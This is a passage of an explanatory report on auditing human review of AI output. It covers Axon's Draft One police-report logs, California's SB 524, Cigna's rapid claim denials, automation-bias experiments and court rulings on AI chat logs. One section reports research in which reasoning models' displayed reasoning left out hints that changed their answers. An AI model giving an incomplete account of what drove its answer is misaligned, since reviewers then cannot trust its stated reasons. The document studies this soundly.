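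For her, a certificate closer to Judge Cronan's would be more useful because it would describe what she did. She might write, "I opened each CV and compared its employment history with the summary." If the company's applicant database records which files she opened, the company can compare her claim with those records. If they show that she opened only 15 of the 200 CVs that morning, the certificate was false for at least 185 applicants. Even if she opened all 200, she may still have missed the six years of night shifts on page two.

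## Police reports drafted by AI: a log that omits the draft

Some police officers already sign a statement like the one the recruiter might sign when they use Draft One, a program that writes police reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports. Errors can be serious because prosecutors rely on police reports to decide on charges, and judges rely on them to decide whether to hold someone before trial. Until December 2025, Axon's log showed that an officer had used Draft One, but not what the program had written.

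### From recording to report

When an officer stops recording, her camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). She selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. She can also type or dictate further details for the program to include. If her department allows it, she can generate a draft from those details without a recording.

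Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the transcript into a narrative. It doesn't process the video, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. Where the transcript lacks information, the draft has a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in.

A model can also infer too much from its input. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites testimony about a medical AI tool that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard.

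The officer is supposed to catch such mistakes. Departments can switch on a setting that adds absurd sentences to the draft, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". The officer can't submit the report until she deletes them. Another setting requires her to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, though moving words counts as changing them.

Before submitting or copying the text, the officer types her name under a statement that, by default, says she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches her recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy. However, she can copy up to half of the draft without signing, 250 characters at a time.

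Some departments keep their reports in Axon's records system, which in 2025 stored the version the officer submitted. In other departments, officers pasted the text into another company's system, and the draft existed only in their browser tab. Once they closed the tab, nobody could recover the draft.

### What EFF found

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on public records and Axon's manuals and marketing. It had requested records that spring from dozens of police agencies, which supplied police reports, emails, contracts, policies, software settings and samples of the audit log.

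The log recorded only three kinds of event related to Draft One: an officer requested a draft, signed the statement, or changed the program's settings. A log from Bishop, California, which EFF reproduces in a guide to requesting such records, lists a draft request and a signature under one officer's name on 6 February 2025. A reviewer could not tell from the log which sentences the officer wrote.

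Axon deliberately left the drafts out of the log. A defence lawyer could ask to see a stored draft, and at a recorded round table Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors.

Axon argued that its log already recorded when officers used the program, and that police had never had to keep unfinished reports. According to EFF, the company promoted the log as its main transparency measure. Another Axon executive argued that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word processor's drafts come from one writer, whereas a Draft One report has two contributors.

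EFF has the better argument. If the department keeps only the final report, a reviewer can't tell whether the software made an error that the officer missed or the officer made it herself. But EFF goes too far in claiming there was "no meaningful way to audit" the program. The log showed that officers used it, and a reviewer who had the body-camera recording could compare the final report with what people said.

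The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list the reports its officers had created with Draft One because "they are not searchable". But the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025. It required officers to put a disclosure at the end of each report, so a records clerk could search for the words "Draft One".

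A keyword search for the disclosure can miss reports drafted by AI, because officers can delete it before copying the text. Axon's log would still contain the request for a draft, but in 2025 a reviewer had to check the logs one officer or one report at a time.

When a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-assisted reports in 2024, Axon first told the department there was no filter for them. Axon then exported a list from its internal tracking and later supplied code so the department could make such lists itself.

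Axon's *FAQ* (2025), from the month before EFF's report, describes a programme in which a language model compares each draft with the submitted report and summarises the changes. Axon could keep these summaries for up to seven years. They might show which errors officers often correct, but Axon removes names and other identifying details, so they would not help in a dispute over a particular report.

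### California and Utah

California's governor signed a law on AI-written police reports on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1, a news site for police. The State of California's *California SB 524* has three main requirements:

- The report must name every AI program the officer used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
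- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The law defines this as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence".
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage, if any, the report came from.

The final text of the bill lets agencies put the notice either on every page or in the body of the report. Police1 and KVPR (2025), a California public radio station, both say it must appear on every page, which an earlier version of the bill did require. One notice in the body would still make the report searchable.

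The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Without this rule, a lawyer could treat a sentence the software invented as something the officer said and later took back. Only the signed report counts as her account, so she can't disown a sentence in it by blaming the AI.

Agencies don't have to mark which passages the AI wrote or keep the versions between the first draft and the final one. The law itself doesn't give anyone a right to see the draft. EFF expects judges, defence lawyers and auditors to use the drafts, and California's public defenders sponsored the bill. The public probably won't see the drafts, because California exempts police narratives from public records requests.

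SB 524 covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. If an officer types her notes into a general chatbot on her own phone, the law may not cover it, and her department would have no draft to keep.

Utah passed its disclosure law, SB 180, earlier in 2025 than California passed its own, although Police1 calls California the first state to require disclosure. According to EFF, Utah requires a disclaimer on reports that contain AI-generated content, and the officer must certify that she checked the report for accuracy. A defence lawyer in Utah can therefore learn that AI was involved and who vouches for the report. California's law should also let defence lawyers there compare the software's version with the officer's.

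### Axon starts keeping drafts

Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with California's law. EFF predicted that Axon would have to change the product, or police would have to save drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon's guide, last revised in May 2026, describes a new feature, scheduled for December 2025, that keeps the original draft, which is the text the officer sees before inserting it into the report and editing it. Axon does not save the later edited versions.

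The feature is off by default because Axon did not want to store drafts before departments had updated their policies. A California department that left it off would have to preserve the drafts some other way or break the law. It is unclear how many departments have switched it on.

A second setting deletes drafts when the department deletes the associated recordings. This could conflict with California's law, which requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report. If a department deletes recordings after two years and reports after ten, the setting would delete the drafts eight years too early. Axon's guide advises departments not to use the setting if they must keep reports longer than recordings.

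The logs have improved too. Administrators can now generate a report of Draft One use across the whole department, which EFF found no way to do in 2025. The logs now also record when Draft One finishes a draft and when someone downloads or deletes one. In its July release notes, Axon (2026) announced a single page that combines audit events previously kept in separate trails.

The log can also show attempts to get around a restriction. Departments can block Draft One for certain incidents, and it is unavailable by default for felonies and arrests. If the program blocks a draft and the officer then enters a less serious charge, the log contains both requests.

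### Police, prosecutors and a sceptical court in 2026

Early in 2026, the San Diego Police Department prohibited officers from producing reports with AI. On 31 July, it asked companies for information about programs that could do so, estimating a contract at $500,000 to $3 million (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The program would have to leave officers in control of the "content and structure of their reports". The department was not yet offering to buy one, but any such tool would have to meet California's requirements.

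San Diego's police chief, Scott Wahl, argued that AI could speed up report writing, while the officers' union wanted the city to fund staffing first (Aarons, 2026, *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*). The evidence for faster reports is weak. The California committee's analysis cites the only randomised trial available in mid-2025, which found no measurable saving in officers' time. Techdirt quotes a Forbes report that many Lafayette officers, after seven months of testing, found that Axon's tool slowed them down.

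Some prosecutors have been more cautious than the police. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any narrative that officers produced with AI. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution, according to WXYZ's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026).

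In a drunk-driving case before a court in Maricopa County, Arizona, in November, the police report disclosed too little about the use of AI. A state trooper had arrested a man on 29 October. The trooper's report described a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It ended with a notice that Truleo, a competitor of Draft One, had helped generate it.

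Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the county's Superior Court said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause and released the suspect, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Prosecutors could still pursue the case.

A first draft and the recording would have helped Fenzel work out how the smell of alcohol got into the report. Truleo worked from audio when the US Justice Department described it in January 2025, and a microphone can't detect a smell. The trooper might have mentioned the smell aloud or added it afterwards, or the software might have made it up. The police department's policy required the trooper to check the draft against the footage and a supervisor to review the report, but the notice did not show whether either had done so.

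Fenzel raised the same concern about a report on a domestic disturbance in the town of Gilbert, which an officer had written using Draft One. He found no probable cause for the felony charge, though mainly because, according to the report, the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about the AI's contribution. Draft One is unavailable for felonies and arrests by default, so Gilbert's police had presumably changed the settings.

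The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had already tried to help officers write better disclosures. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, revealed an email the office had sent to police agencies. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), the office admitted in the email that prosecutors did not know exactly what judges expected. The outlet presents the guidance as a response to both of Fenzel's decisions, but the email is dated 10 November, two days before the Gilbert arrest.

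The office's proposed disclosure states that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. Draft One writes the first version of a report from a transcript, so the disclosure would better suit a program that edits an officer's own text. An officer who adds the proposed wording to every report could sign a false statement, and a court would struggle to notice without the draft.

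### What a first draft can settle

Suppose an officer questions a man about a stolen bicycle. The man says "yeah" several times to show that he is listening, and the signed report states that he admitted taking it. EFF warns of this kind of misreading. The man denies making any admission, and his lawyer wants to know where the statement in the report came from.

The lawyer would learn from the log EFF described that the officer requested a draft at 11:10 p.m. and signed the report at 11:16. This answers the first of the five questions, whether AI was used. If the department also kept the first draft, the lawyer could see what the program wrote. If the admission isn't in that draft, the officer added it later.

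If the admission is in the draft, the software may have misread the transcript, or the officer may have typed "admitted taking bike" into the box for further details. Axon stores whether officers entered anything there, but not what they entered. The draft is therefore only a partial answer to the second question, because the lawyer may not have everything that went into it.

Comparing the draft with the signed report would show what the officer changed overall, which partly answers the third question. It wouldn't show whether she replayed the recording, and she may have made few edits because the draft was accurate or because she read it carelessly. Axon also plans to reduce the editing that drafts need. Its *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains how Draft One would learn each department's preferred style from earlier drafts and reports.

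It is harder to establish whether the draft changed any decision. The officer might have misheard "yeah" as an admission and written the same sentence herself. Her notes from before she saw the draft would be better evidence of that. The prosecutor might have charged the man anyway because a witness saw him with the bicycle. Those reasons would be in the prosecutor's file.

The lawyer needs the recording to find out whether the report was right. California's law requires the audit trail to identify the recording, but does not itself require the department to keep it. If the department deletes it before anyone reviews the case, the lawyer can prove that the software wrote "admitted" but can't play back what the man said.

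## What logs show about a person's own judgement

When a person signs off on an AI's output, their judgement can't be observed. Reviewers have to infer it from how long the person spent, what they edited, how often they overrode the AI, which sources they opened and what reasons they typed. If a police officer makes few edits to an AI draft, for example, it is hard to tell how carefully she read it.

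### Traces of attention

Time intervals in a log are most informative when they are very short. Nobody can read a two-page CV in two seconds, so if the recruiter first opened the man's CV two seconds before rejecting him, she did not read it before deciding. A long interval proves much less. If his summary stayed on her screen for six minutes, she may have been comparing it with the CV or talking on the phone.

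Logs of opened files are also more informative when they have no entry for a file than when they have one. If she could have read the CV only in the company's database, the lack of an entry is good evidence that she relied on the summary, but an entry doesn't show that she read as far as page two.

The number of edits or overrides depends on how good the AI's output was and on how much work a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when a correction took extra effort. If the recruiter can accept a recommendation with one click but must type an explanation to override it, her employer will probably record fewer overrides, whatever she thinks of the recommendations. Draft One's minimum-edit setting instead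 increases the number of recorded edits, which an officer can make just by moving words around.

A short conversation with the AI is also easy to misread. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 43 American doctors diagnose written cases before getting an AI system's opinion. Fourteen of them typed nothing to the AI beyond what the task required, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading its opinion. A reviewer with only the chat log might have concluded that the AI hardly influenced them.

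### 1.2 seconds per claim

In one well-documented case, time records alone cast serious doubt on whether anyone had exercised judgement. Cigna, a large American health insurer, was using a simple matching system, not a language model. The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. Cigna pays automatically if the codes match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company.

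In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors were signing denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor who used to work there said 50 denials took ten seconds.

A short average review time can include a few careful reviews, but it limits how many there could be. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Reviewing 3,000 of those claims for two minutes each would take all 100 hours, so at most 1% of the claims could have received two minutes or more.

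The number of denials supports the same conclusion without relying on the timing. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards, and one director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 hours a week, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim.

These figures are strong evidence about the third of the five questions, what the person did with the output. They do not show how many denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. An outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. But one case can't establish an error rate, and successful appeals are a poor guide to it because few people appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials.

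### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and denied that Cigna doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer statement, Cigna said that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that patients had already received their treatment. It also said that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* describes this as individual review, with no more than 50 claims sent to a doctor at a time.

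The criticism was about the claims Cigna denied, so the 94% figure doesn't answer it. Cigna's better argument is that the rule is simple. If its policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can see a mismatch without opening the patient's file. But then the rule determines the outcome, and the doctor's signature adds little. Fifty denials in ten seconds are also hard to reconcile with "individual review".

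Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that it was an algorithm. For a reviewer, the label matters less than whether the doctor examined the claim, because a doctor can approve a batch from a simple matching program as carelessly as one from a language model.

In May 2023, a US House committee asked Cigna how many denials each medical director had issued and how often appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. Several state regulators also said they would look more closely at such practices, and customers sued Cigna in July.

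In March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to continue (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and he ruled that Cigna could not reasonably interpret this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. He did not find that the doctors had worked this way, because a court generally assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

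Missing records helped Cigna against three of the plaintiffs. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The three plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not processed their claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its use. This inference depends on how strong the evidence is that the system always produces a letter, since systems can fail to create records they should, as Copilot's missing audit entries show.

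By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### Two recruiters with the same log

Most records are less extreme than Cigna's. Suppose the warehouse company's assistant now recommends whether to shortlist or reject each applicant. A recruiter decides on 1,000 applications for five jobs, spending a plausible 72 seconds on each, and her final decision matches the recommendation 950 times. She may be forming her own view and usually agreeing with the assistant, or she may often be giving up her own view to follow it.

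| | Independent recruiter | Deferential recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the assistant at first | 50 | 200 |
| Switched to its recommendation | 0 | 150 |
| Still disagreed at the end | 50 | 50 |
| Switching rate | 0% | 75% |

If the log contains only the recommendations and the final decisions, the two recruiters can have identical logs, right down to the names of the 50 applicants. If *d* is the share of applications on which a recruiter disagrees at first, and *s* is the share of those disagreements in which she switches, then

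final disagreement = *d* × (1 − *s*)

A recruiter who initially disagrees with 5% of the assistant's recommendations and never switches to its view will reject 5% of them (0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05). A recruiter who disagrees with 20% but switches in 75% of those cases will also reject 5% (0.20 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05), as will one who disagrees with every recommendation but switches 95% of the time. This assumes that nobody who agrees at first later rejects the recommendation. Even with a log of 10,000 applications, a reviewer can't work out both how often a recruiter disagreed at first and how often she switched, because the rejection rate gives one equation with two unknowns.

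A high agreement rate is weak evidence of automation bias. If the assistant shortlists 12 of every 200 applicants, a recruiter who clicks "reject" every time without reading anything will still agree with it in 94% of cases. Reviewers should at least count agreement on shortlisted and rejected applicants separately.

To distinguish the two recruiters, the company has to record what each thinks before she sees the recommendation. Researchers do this with a method called the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating.

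The recruiter could similarly read a CV and choose "shortlist" or "reject" before the software shows the recommendation. The log would then record both her choice and the recommendation. The software would also have to hide the assistant's summary until then, because reading a summary that leaves out six years of night shifts would influence her choice.

### Weight of advice

The switching rate treats every decision as yes or no. If the recruiter gives scores instead, a reviewer can measure how far the advice moved her. Suppose she scores an applicant's suitability at 40 out of 100, the assistant suggests 60, and she settles on 55. Her *weight of advice* is

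(final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial) = (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75

She moved three-quarters of the way to the assistant's score, which gives a value of 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she kept her own score, and 1 that she adopted the assistant's. The value would be negative if she moved away from the assistant's score and above 1 if she went past it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out several weaknesses of this formula. The result is undefined when the initial score equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Researchers often replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, which hides unusual reactions. When the initial score is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large result. For example, if the recruiter starts at 59, sees 60 and ends at 62, her weight of advice is 3.

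They use another version that always stays between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This also gives 0.75 for a final score of 55. But it gives 0.75 for a final score of 70 too, where the original formula gives 1.5 because the recruiter has gone well past the assistant's 60. An employer should therefore store the three scores themselves, so that a reviewer can calculate either measure.

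Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is independent of a person's own estimate and about as accurate. A recruiter who moves three-quarters of the way (a weight of 0.75) may be relying too much on a poor assistant, or too little on one that is much more accurate than the recruiter.

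### When switching is right

The deferential recruiter's 150 switches may have been good decisions. If the assistant identified a required forklift licence that she had overlooked, she was right to change her mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know which recommendations were correct.

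Suppose the assistant was right in 160 of the 200 initial disagreements. The recruiter switched to its answer in 140 of those cases and in 10 of the 40 where it was wrong, so her errors on these applications fell from 160 to 30. Now suppose the assistant was right in only 60 of the 200. She switched in 45 of those cases and in 105 of the 140 where it was wrong, so her errors rose from 60 to 120. Her switching rate is 75% either way, but in the second case she switched just as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

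In hiring, the correct decision is often unknown because the company can see how the people it hires perform, but not how the applicants it rejects would have performed. It could ask experienced managers to assess a random sample of full CVs without telling them what the recruiter or the AI assistant had decided. The managers might also be wrong, but their assessments would be independent of those decisions.

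*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some studies compare the accuracy of people with AI to that of people alone, rather than classifying individual decisions. This comparison can help an employer decide whether to keep an assistant, but a reviewer can't use it to judge whether the recruiter was right to follow the assistant when she rejected this man.

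### Experiments on following wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI system's predictions. With the predictions, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the experts followed the AI and moved their estimate to the other side of 25%. This corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. The AI improved the estimates overall but made this yes-or-no judgement slightly worse.

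The 38 harmful switches are 7% of the 560 assessments, but this understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the AI gave wrong advice. In many assessments, this error wasn't possible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. However, some of the switches may not have been due to the AI. People can give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart, and no group repeated the task without AI.

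The ten-second limit did not make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in each condition. But when they occurred, the average error was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, a difference that a count of switches would miss.

A shorter gap between the two answers makes it easier to attribute a change to the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked people to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them answer again. The participants were 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military training may explain the difference, though the experiment can't prove this.

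Rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A review that checks only for automation bias would miss this kind of mistake.

In the experiment closest to the recruiter's work, people followed biased advice very closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States screen fictitious résumés with a simulated AI system. They had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates. Two White candidates and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

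Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the system recommended only candidates from one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the system's bias was more moderate, they copied its preferences almost exactly.

Because the candidates were about equally good, participants lost little by following the recommendation. They might have resisted more if it had favoured someone obviously worse. They were also online participants, not professional recruiters. But real shortlists often include close calls, and applicants disadvantaged by a biased recommendation would still have a serious complaint.

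### The price of asking first

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Giving a first answer can therefore change a person's final decision as well as measure their own judgement. Users may not welcome the extra step. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people rate methods that encourage deliberation less favourably, even though these methods can reduce over-reliance.

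In a trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 doctors could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start, while the other 43 answered first and consulted it afterwards. The second group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after, though some of that gain may have come from looking at the case again. The doctors who used AI from the start scored 85%, but the three-point difference between the groups could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, they scored 8.9% higher than the second group, a statistically significant difference.

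Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI and 631 seconds when the AI answered first. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

In this trial, asking doctors for their own answers first probably took some extra time and did not make them more accurate than starting with the AI. It did produce a record of the AI's influence. After the doctors consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The same count was impossible for the AI-first group because those doctors had no earlier answers to compare.

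In the trial, the doctors pasted their own answers into the AI system along with the case, a design mistake that an employer could easily repeat. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but it seems to have copied from the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it had not. The warehouse company should therefore withhold the recruiter's first choice from the assistant until it has made its recommendation. Otherwise, the two may agree partly because the assistant copied her choice.

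At 72 seconds per CV, judging all 1,000 applications before seeing any recommendations would take 20 hours, probably much of the time the assistant was meant to save. The company could instead ask recruiters to do this for a random 100, which would take two hours. In that sample, the independent recruiter would disagree with the assistant about five times and never switch, while the deferential one would disagree about 20 times and switch about 15 times, so the sample would probably be enough to tell them apart.

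The recruiter may read the sampled CVs more carefully than the rest. The company can check for this by comparing her final decisions on sampled and ordinary applications. If she agrees with the assistant on 95% of ordinary applications but only 85% of sampled ones, being asked first has probably changed how she decides, and the sample doesn't describe her usual practice. She could also make the exercise useless by clicking "reject" before reading anything.

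Who sees the results also affects how people respond to AI advice. The freelancers in Almog's experiment accepted less of an AI's good advice when an evaluator could see them change their answers. The recruiter may stick to first answers she knows are wrong if her manager treats every change as a sign of weakness.

### Reasons people write afterwards

People can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, so a typed reason may be less direct evidence of what someone was thinking than it seems. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed in only about a quarter of these trials. In many of the others, they readily explained the choice, sometimes by pointing to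 features of the face they had rejected.

People can also be wrong about how much an AI system influenced them, so a recruiter who later writes "I made my own decision" may be honest but mistaken. Wilson and colleagues asked their participants afterwards how important the recommendations had been. Among those who answered "not important", choices still shifted by about 49 percentage points on average when the system's severe bias ran counter to common racial stereotypes, but by only four points when it matched them.

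People sometimes sign reasons they did not work out themselves. The letter refusing van Terheyden's test as not medically necessary carried a medical director's signature, but according to ProPublica's account of the system, the director would not have opened van Terheyden's file.

Written reasons are still useful because other people can check them. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previous vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden could point out that he needed the test to document one. An outside reviewer then had a specific claim to assess, whether or not it was the doctor's real reason for upholding the denial.

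The recruiter's company should ask for reasons that refer to facts, so that a reviewer can check them. A reviewer can't check "not a strong fit", but if she wrote "less than five years' experience running a shift", the reviewer could turn to page two of the man's CV and see that she was wrong. If she wrote her reason before seeing the assistant's recommendation, she couldn't borrow its explanation, though she could still leave out something that influenced her.

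### Reasons a model displays

Many AI models write out reasoning steps before they answer, but these steps can omit things that influenced the answer, so they may not fully explain to a reviewer why an assistant recommended rejection. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models changed their answers to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's displayed reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

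Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to a current assistant. The hints were also artificial. But the experiment shows that a detailed explanation can omit something that changed the answer, which fits what Roy and colleagues found in résumé screening.

An explanation can also make the recruiter a worse judge of the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, although they reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. If an assistant quotes the relevant line of the CV, the recruiter can check it in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about the candidate's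 "overall profile" may only make her more confident.

A reviewer can treat an assistant's stated reason as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the stated reason for rejecting an applicant was too little supervisory experience. The reviewer could copy several hundred CVs, add six years of supervisory experience to each copy, and compare the assistant's recommendations for the copies and the originals. If the recommendations hardly change, the assistant probably gives little weight to supervisory experience.

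## What investigators, courts and the public have learned from logs

A reviewer who wants to run such a test needs the CVs, the assistant's instructions and its recommendations, all of which are held by the company that rejected the applicant. The reviewer's access to them depends on the route used. A court can order one side in a lawsuit to hand over records to the other, and public-records laws cover officials. An outside investigator usually sees what the company agrees to show, and a client with a complaint may have only the finished work.

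### Court rulings on private chats

In November 2025, FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. Agents seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. He had used Claude to work out a possible defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. Prosecutors did not need Anthropic's logs because Heppner had kept copies.

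His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine barred the prosecution from using the documents. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and the doctrine protects material prepared for a legal dispute. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had decided.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both the privilege claim and the work-product claim. On privilege, he wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers had also not told him to seek legal advice from Claude. Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because he read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own.

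Rakoff relied on what Heppner's lawyers told him, not on the text of the chats, to settle these questions. The lawyers said that they "did not direct" Heppner to use Claude, and that the documents affected their later strategy but did not reflect their strategy when Heppner wrote them. Rakoff added that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. A chat log would not normally show whether a lawyer had suggested the chat over the phone.

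The prosecutors also asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it replied that it was not a lawyer. Rakoff cited this as evidence that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, but the reply doesn't show what Claude had told Heppner months earlier.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Detroit reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing for employment discrimination and had used ChatGPT to help with drafting. The defendants demanded "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. She objected that they "cannot discover what I think", as *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* reports.

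The magistrate judge, Anthony Patti, refused the demand, so the defendants learned nothing from her chats. The rule for civil cases protects documents that a party prepares for litigation, even if no lawyer was involved. A party gives up this protection by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. Using ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs are "tools, not persons", Patti wrote, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). He also called the defendants' motion "a fishing expedition".

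Other judges have since allowed limited access. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March 2026, a worker without a lawyer had to name the AI tool he used but did not have to hand over his conversations, according to *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026). The company he was suing wanted to know whether he had exposed its confidential documents and needed the tool's name to assess the tool's safeguards.

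In June, a Texas judge privately read one party's ChatGPT conversations before deciding what the other side could see. He ruled that such conversations can be protected, but ordered the party to produce the pages that did not qualify for protection, along with any evidence from the case that it had shared with ChatGPT (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). Private review lets someone other than the log's owner decide what is relevant without first showing everything to an opponent.

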